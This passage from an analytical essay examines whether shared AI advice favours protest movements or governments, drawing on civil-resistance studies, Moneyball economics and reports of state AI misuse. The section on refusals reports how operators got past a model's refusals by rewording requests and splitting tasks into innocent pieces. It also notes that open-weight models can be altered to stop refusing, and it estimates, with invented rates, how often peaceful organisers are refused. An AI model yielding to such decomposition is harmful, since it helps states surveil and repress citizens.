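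Trainers may have picked movements that already looked likely to win. Chenoweth and Stephan acknowledge this. They argue that it is less of a problem for training before a campaign began, but trainers could still have recognised promising groups early. The results for early training also come from comparing two variables at a time, without adjusting for how free or rich each country was. The study's publisher, the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, has supported such training. Randomised trials would be much better evidence, and the United States Institute of Peace was running them on its own courses in Tunisia, Nicaragua and Sudan when the study came out.

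Workshops also provide more than advice. Egyptian activists said that sessions led by Serbians, Ukrainians and South Africans taught them new tactics and helped them build coalitions. Chenoweth and Stephan think the relationships people form there and the time they get to plan together may matter even more than the skills. An AI adviser could teach the 300 activists the whole course in a weekend, but it wouldn't introduce them to people they could trust in other cities.

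### Baseball after *Moneyball*

In 2002 the Oakland Athletics won 103 baseball games, as many as the New York Yankees, who spent about three times as much on players. Michael Lewis explained how in his 2003 bestseller *Moneyball*. A batter can reach base by hitting the ball or by drawing a walk, which he gets when the pitcher throws four bad pitches. On-base percentage counts walks, so it predicts which teams will win better than the traditional statistic, batting average, which ignores them. Other teams underpaid players who drew a lot of walks, so Oakland could sign them cheaply.

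The economists Jahn Hakes and Raymond Sauer tested this claim in 2006. They found that teams underpaid players for reaching base, relative to hitting with power, until 2003. The gap abruptly reversed in 2004, the year after *Moneyball* came out. Their later paper, *The Moneyball Anomaly and Payroll Efficiency*, used more seasons of data and found that pay for drawing walks jumped in 2004, then dropped back over the next two years.

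*Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market* (Baumer and Zimbalist, 2014) extended the data to cover 1985 to 2012 and interpreted the jump as part of a slower change. Between 1998 and 2002, teams paid about three times as much for power as for walks that contributed equally to scoring. From 2003 to 2007, they paid only about 1.2 times as much for power. Drawing one extra walk per hundred turns at bat could have raised the salary of an average outfielder who was free to sign with any team by about $36,000 in 2000 and about $125,000 in 2010.

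Other researchers disagree about the correction. Holmes, Simmons and Berri, in *Moneyball and the Baseball Players’ Labor Market*, found no long-term change in how teams paid for on-base percentage. Baseball Prospectus describes a later study that did find a long-term change, starting soon after the book *Moneyball* was published. Audette (2020), in *A Replication and Cross-Validation of Hakes and Sauer*, reproduced the original result but doubted whether the model held up on newer data.

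Hakes and Sauer also expected money to matter more once every team knew what players were worth, because rich teams would stop wasting it. The claim that equal advice makes resources decisive rests on the same argument. Hakes and Sauer's payroll figures seemed to support their prediction, but Baumer and Zimbalist used the league's official figures and found no such trend.

| Seasons | Variation in teams' winning percentage explained by payroll | Extra wins per season from spending twice the average |
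|---|---|---|
| 1985–1997 | 17% | 15 |
| 1998–2002 | 30% | 17 |
| 2003–2007 | 26% | 14 |
| 2008–2012 | 17% | 12 |

The last column converts their results into wins over a 162-game season. The differences between periods are small enough to be due to chance, so the data don't show that payroll came to matter less. But they also don't support the prediction that it would matter more.

One reason may be that teams kept finding new advantages. Baumer and Zimbalist say that analysts moved on to harder problems, such as measuring how much ground a fielder covers, and that teams now guard their findings closely. Also, if every team overpays for players who draw walks, a manager who ignores the statistics can find bargains among other players.

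The Tampa Bay Rays reached the World Series in 2008 and 2020 with some of the lowest payrolls in the league, helped by unusual ways of positioning fielders and using pitchers. Rich teams could copy those ideas or hire the people behind them. In 2014 the Los Angeles Dodgers hired Andrew Friedman, who had built the Rays' team. The Dodgers beat the Rays in the 2020 World Series with a far larger payroll, and won again in 2024 and 2025. Friedman's move shows how a rich side can hire a poor side's strategist, though a few championships don't establish a trend.

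Baseball's rules also protect poor teams. Even the richest team can't field extra players. Teams can pay even stars close to the league minimum ($490,000 in 2013) in their first few seasons. Oakland's best pitchers in 2002 were young and cheap, so its success didn't come only from buying players who drew walks.

### How the two cases compare

| | Civil resistance | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| What both sides learned | How unarmed movements remove rulers | Which skills win games |
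| Who could act on it | Movements able to organise large numbers of people, and governments with police and money | Any team with a player's contract to offer |
| How fast the edge closed | About a decade after Serbia's revolution, if governments' learning explains the fall | Within a year or two of the book by some estimates, more gradually by others |
| Whether a new edge opened | Movements found new tactics, but there is no clear recovery in success rates | Yes, though rich teams could copy it or hire its inventors |

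The results may differ because of what each side needed to use its knowledge. A government that learns how movements win can respond with surveillance, tax inspectors and bribes, which a movement can't match. A rich baseball team that learns the value of walks still has to fill the same number of positions as every other team. On this evidence, shared knowledge hurts the weaker side most when the stronger side has resources that make the knowledge more useful and no rules limit their use. Elections and courts can provide such limits if the government respects them; in Serbia, a vote for the students counted as much as a vote for the government.

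Superhuman advice could help movements in ways that Sharp's handbook can't. The handbook gives everyone the same general principles, whereas a superhuman adviser could have told Sudan's activists in 2011 why copying Egypt wouldn't work in Khartoum. It could also suggest a new plan each time the government countered the last one.

But activists had a head start with the handbook. Otpor and the movements that followed it often faced governments that underestimated unarmed protest, and those governments took years to catch up. If both sides get a new adviser at the same time, the movement has no head start in which to win.

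Baseball teams were answering a narrow question with plenty of data. They could test an idea over 162 games a year and try again the next season if it failed. A movement has far less data and may get only one attempt, so an adviser's answers would be less certain. Baseball's new advantages also depended on secrecy. If every team had an equally good adviser, each would probably find the next undervalued skill at about the same time, unless one had data the others lacked.

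## Whether rivals can really get and use the same advice

Baseball teams all had the same published statistics and played by the same rules. A government and a protest movement are unlikely to be that equal, even if both use AI. To get and use equally good advice, both need an equally good model that will answer their questions, equally good information to give it, a way to keep their questions secret, and the means to act on the answers. In late 2026 they are closest to equal in access to a model, while governments usually have the advantage in the other three.

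### What each side uses AI for now

*How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) describes an attempt to equip dissidents with AI by the Human Rights Foundation, a charity that supports them. That year the foundation began running "Agent Camps", where activists learn to use personal AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Alex Gladstein, who works for the foundation, says activists can now produce in minutes or hours, for $10 or $100, what used to take weeks or months and cost $10,000 or $100,000. He expects dissidents to gain more than dictators, who already have PR companies, banks and investigators.

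He is an advocate describing his own organisation's project, and the essay doesn't name a campaign that an agent helped to win. Most of its examples are of cheaper staff work, such as building websites, booking travel and drafting an annual report for donors. At an event the Human Rights Foundation sponsored, eight dissidents worked with software developers to build tools in 28 hours. This kind of help gives a movement more time and money, but not advice on whether to strike or boycott.

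In *Resistance.ai*, Hibbard (2026) proposes putting a nonviolence adviser on every phone, which is closer to strategic advice. Users would load Gene Sharp's books into a commercial AI such as Claude, tell it to put their safety first and leave decisions to them, and describe their movement's situation. The AI would then suggest the options Sharp might have recommended. The police can load the same books. According to Hibbard, the head of the institute that Sharp founded broadly supports such advisers, and a Serbian protest group is developing one called GENE. Hibbard doesn't report any test of how good the advice is.

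Micah White, who helped start the Occupy Wall Street protests in 2011, has already built a similar adviser, an app called Outcry that runs entirely on the user's own device. Gizmodo's *Occupy Wall Street Co-Founder Built an AI App to Help Activists* says the app could be valuable for beginners, but calls its information "pretty high-level and general". The app offered little on local groups in New York, partly because it works offline.

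Many organisers don't want AI to decide their strategy. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) reports on a Harvard workshop where activists and researchers agreed that people should keep responsibility for strategy and use AI for jobs such as summarising, cleaning data and contacting supporters. Participants disagreed about how much AI should influence decisions. They also discussed giving a model the movement's plan and asking how the government might respond. Some activists do use AI for strategy. One, writing for Harvard's Ash Center, uses it this way almost daily and suggests asking it to help "plan our movement's next move".

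The best evidence on governments comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes surveillance operations that the company found and shut down between January and July 2026. Governments and their contractors used AI mainly in place of staff. A Chinese intelligence unit that watches religious groups replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. An Iranian unit used Claude to do the work of an engineering department.

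A few of the cases came closer to strategy. One operator, probably working for Chinese state security, used Claude to plan how to recruit informants among people with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude scored how approachable each candidate was, drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, which the operator couldn't speak, and gave advice during the conversations. The same operator also planned a campaign of mass complaints and fake accounts against Uyghur journalists abroad. These were plans for particular operations, though, not advice on how a government should deal with its opponents.

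### Access to an equally good model

The best models are closed, meaning they run on their makers' computers and the makers decide who can use them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without permission. So an underdog that can't get a closed model, or doesn't trust one, can still get advice from an open-weight model, though not the best advice.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the open-weight leader's score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leader, a Chinese model called Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

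Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer one in cybersecurity. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. None of these measures tests strategic advice, but the private tests may be a better guide to it because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen, and a real conflict involves many such questions.

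A delay of a few months matters only if advisers are improving quickly. Suppose the best adviser improves by 1 unit a year on the scale of the one-line model, both sides follow their advice fully, and the movement has a resource handicap of 2. The movement then wins 12% of the time if the advisers are equal, and about 10% if its adviser is three months behind.

The government might also have a model that the public can't use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the government's adviser is six months ahead of the best public one, the movement's adviser is nine months behind the government's, and the movement's chance of success falls to about 6%. The rate of improvement is invented, but the example shows that access to unreleased models could matter more than the difference between open and closed ones.

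Gladstein thinks the latest open-weight models are all activists need, because the newest closed models don't make agents much better. That may be true for writing donor reports, but in a contest the side with the weaker adviser can be at a disadvantage, as it was in Anthropic's market experiment.

Even a free model can be hard to run. Kimi K3 came out in July and, according to the investor Tunguz, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model). At half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, roughly a hundred times the memory of a good phone. A movement would have to rent computers or settle for a much smaller model. By May 2026 an iPhone could run a chatbot without an internet connection, but not one that would match a ministry's chatbot.

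Governments can also interfere with access:

- They can regulate AI services. China requires identity checks and human review of politically sensitive functions, as *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes.
- They can shut down the internet, which Chenoweth and colleagues call an obvious concern for movements that depend on online models.
- They could try to ban open-weight models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

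Companies' own rules can hurt dissidents too. Anthropic, for example, doesn't allow people in Iran to use Claude, whether they are dissidents or members of the security services. The Iranian units got access anyway. Dissidents can use the same tricks to hide their location, but they risk arrest if the police notice.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, which could be a problem for China's opponents. *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #7*, from the Human Rights Foundation, says developers train Chinese models to repeat Communist Party propaganda. If so, a Tibetan group might get worse advice from a Chinese model like Kimi than a group in Peru would.

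### Whether the model will answer

Refusals should help peaceful movements, because a request to plan a march looks less harmful than a request to choose which citizens to intimidate. Claude refused some of the worst requests in Anthropic's cases, including several for covert interrogation and for fake identities on a large scale.

But the people making the requests often got around Claude's refusals. Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest. The user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which included questioning them and stopping them from petitioning the government. In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but refused less reliably when the user split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Claude also refused when two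 other Iranian units openly asked it to profile people or write propaganda, but it did much of the programming for their surveillance tools.

If a model refuses to help, a government can also do the work without it, while a movement of 300 volunteers has fewer people to do so. CyberScoop reports that a Chinese law enforcement official asked ChatGPT to plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the official's questions a few weeks later indicated that the campaign had gone ahead anyway.

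Anthropic also banned opposition groups. One operation, which the company linked to the exiled People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, used Claude to study about 8,400 of an activist's messages and then impersonate him to his contacts. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 accounts to produce fake news in support of the party that lost power in 2024. Both operations deceived people on a large scale, so the bans don't show how models treat peaceful organisers.

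Peaceful organisers have more reason to worry about refusals meant for violent groups, because both groups ask some of the same questions. Both may want to know how to keep a meeting secret, how the police will respond, or which building the government most needs to keep control of. Suppose 100,000 people ask such questions and 100 of them plan violence. If a model refuses 90% of the violent people and 2% of the peaceful ones, it will turn away 90 violent people and about 2,000 peaceful ones.

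Those rates are invented. Researchers could measure the real ones by sending models the same question from a student group, a banned party, an armed group and a police force, then comparing how often the models refuse each one. The results would probably depend on the country, since a protest that is legal in Norway may be a crime in Belarus.

Anyone with the skill can modify an open-weight model so that it stops refusing requests. That would let peaceful organisers get its advice, but it would also remove an obstacle for violent ones.

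### What each side can tell its adviser

A strategist who knows which officers are unhappy will give better advice than an equally clever one who has to guess. Governments can collect far more of this kind of information than movements can, and AI is making the collection cheaper for them.

In the largest case in Anthropic's report, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system covers all three national mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards. It collects calls and text messages, recognises people by their voices when they change SIM cards, and estimates who has been meeting in secret. An AI model can write a file on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant designed the system to bypass this requirement.

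In Iran, two security units fed information into a shared system called Arman, whose files include a person's beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. It also used Claude to help analyse about 155,000 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts from them.

Challengers can collect information too, especially from public sources. The operation linked to the People's Mojahedin gathered posts from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by age, job, politics and arrest history. But it couldn't order a phone company to hand over its records.

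A movement knows most about its own members and neighbours. Chenoweth and colleagues suggest using AI to analyse what volunteers hear when they go door to door. Gladstein proposes an "organizational brain", an AI that receives transcripts of staff meetings, weekly updates and internal messages so that leaders can ask it anything about their group. It would have much more information about the group than an outside adviser, but the police would also learn much more by seizing it.

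More information doesn't always improve a government's advice, because officials in an autocracy often falsify their reports. Phone records are harder to falsify and show who met whom, but they don't show what would change those people's minds. If a movement's members are the cousins and classmates of soldiers whose loyalty is in doubt, the movement may know more than the government about what would sway those soldiers.

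### Keeping the questions secret

A list of the questions a movement has asked its adviser would be very useful to the police, because it would show what the movement is considering and what it fears. With that list, the government also wouldn't have to predict what a shared model will recommend.

Users of a closed model have to trust the company that runs it. Gladstein warns that such companies can monitor users, censor them or cut them off, by choice or because a government forces them to. The foundation therefore also offers a model inside a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of a cloud computer that the operator can't read. Activists decide which questions need that protection and which they can send to a better model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

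| How the movement runs its adviser | Who else might read the questions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model from a company | The company, and any government that can compel it | The company can block the account |
| Open-weight model in a sealed cloud computer | Not the cloud operator, if the seal works | Needs the internet, and the model is some months behind |
| Open-weight model on the group's own servers | Anyone who hacks or seizes the servers | The hardware is expensive |
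| Small model on a phone | Anyone who hacks or seizes the phone | The advice is weaker |

Governments that use closed models have the same problem. The Chinese official who asked ChatGPT for help also used it to edit reports, and this exposed a worldwide campaign to harass and silence China's critics. Anthropic could describe its cases in such detail because it could see what users had asked Claude to do.

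But a government can more easily afford to run its own models. The Malian system runs on local models in the intelligence service's facilities, so although Anthropic banned the consultant who built it, the company couldn't switch the system off.

The known cases are therefore probably a biased sample, because a security service that runs its own model doesn't appear in a company's report. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, analysed Anthropic's cases for Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital surveillance. According to a summary by the anoni.net community (2026), they say that the report covers only what Anthropic could detect in a short period, and that it isn't always certain who was responsible. They also think OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may have had similar cases, but those companies don't publish reports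 in a standard form that allows comparison.

Running a model on a phone keeps the questions secret only if the phone is secure. Deibert (2026), who directs Citizen Lab, told a Canadian parliamentary committee how Saudi intelligence infected the phone of the dissident Omar Abdulaziz with Pegasus, a commercial spyware program. Saudi intelligence listened to his conversations with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi for months before Khashoggi's murder in 2018. Pegasus gives its operator complete access to a phone, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Silenced by Surveillance*, so that access would include any adviser on it.

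Hibbard suggests that dissidents hide their use of AI with a VPN, which conceals the sites a person visits, or have friends in democratic countries ask the questions and send back encrypted answers. These precautions are sensible but can attract attention, since the Malian system flags people who use VPNs or encryption. One of the Iranian operations in Anthropic's report built web pages that appeared to offer tools for getting round censorship but were designed to infect the devices of visitors from Iran. Asking friends abroad avoids some of this risk, but the answers may arrive too late to help during a march.

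White, who made Outcry, hopes for a different kind of protection. In *The Coordination Problem*, he imagines every activist carrying a local model that no government can switch off. Each model would give its owner different suggestions that fit together with the others, so police who captured one phone would learn only part of the plan. But the models would need a way to coordinate without sending messages that the police could intercept.

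### What equal access would leave unequal

Even if both sides had the same model, with no refusals, equally good information and perfect secrecy, they would still have different means of acting on its advice.

A movement could get the same analysis as a government and be unable to act on it. The operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Anthropic points out that only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage. In another Chinese case, Claude wrote reports recommending enforcement actions that only a government could carry out.

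Governments can still target people who have left the country. *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (2025) cites Freedom House's finding that 48 governments physically targeted people in 103 other countries between 2014 and 2024. One Chinese security bureau asked Claude for the start, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. According to the anoni.net summary, Pundyk and colleagues note that Anthropic's report doesn't prove that any of this scouting led to a physical attack.

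They also argue that AI replaces some of the linguists, analysts and engineers that such surveillance used to need, so a few people can now supervise partly automated monitoring. This could matter a great deal to a small movement. Suppose the movement has 300 activists, and the ministry has 20 analysts who can each follow 5 people. The ministry can watch 100 of the activists, and the other 200 can take over the sensitive work. If AI lets each analyst follow 50 people, the ministry can watch all 300 activists and 700 of their friends.

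Movements have means of their own, because rulers depend on other people's cooperation. A government can arrest dockworkers for striking, but it can't easily make them load ships well. If enough dockworkers, clerks and soldiers trust a movement, it has power that the government can't simply buy.

But the government can try to stop a movement from building that trust. Suppose both advisers conclude that the outcome of the dispute over the postponed election depends on three union organisers at the port. The activists can ask them for help, but the government can tap their phones, arrest them and offer the other dockworkers a pay rise. The movement's adviser may predict this and suggest replacements, but it can't get the organisers out of jail or match the pay rise.
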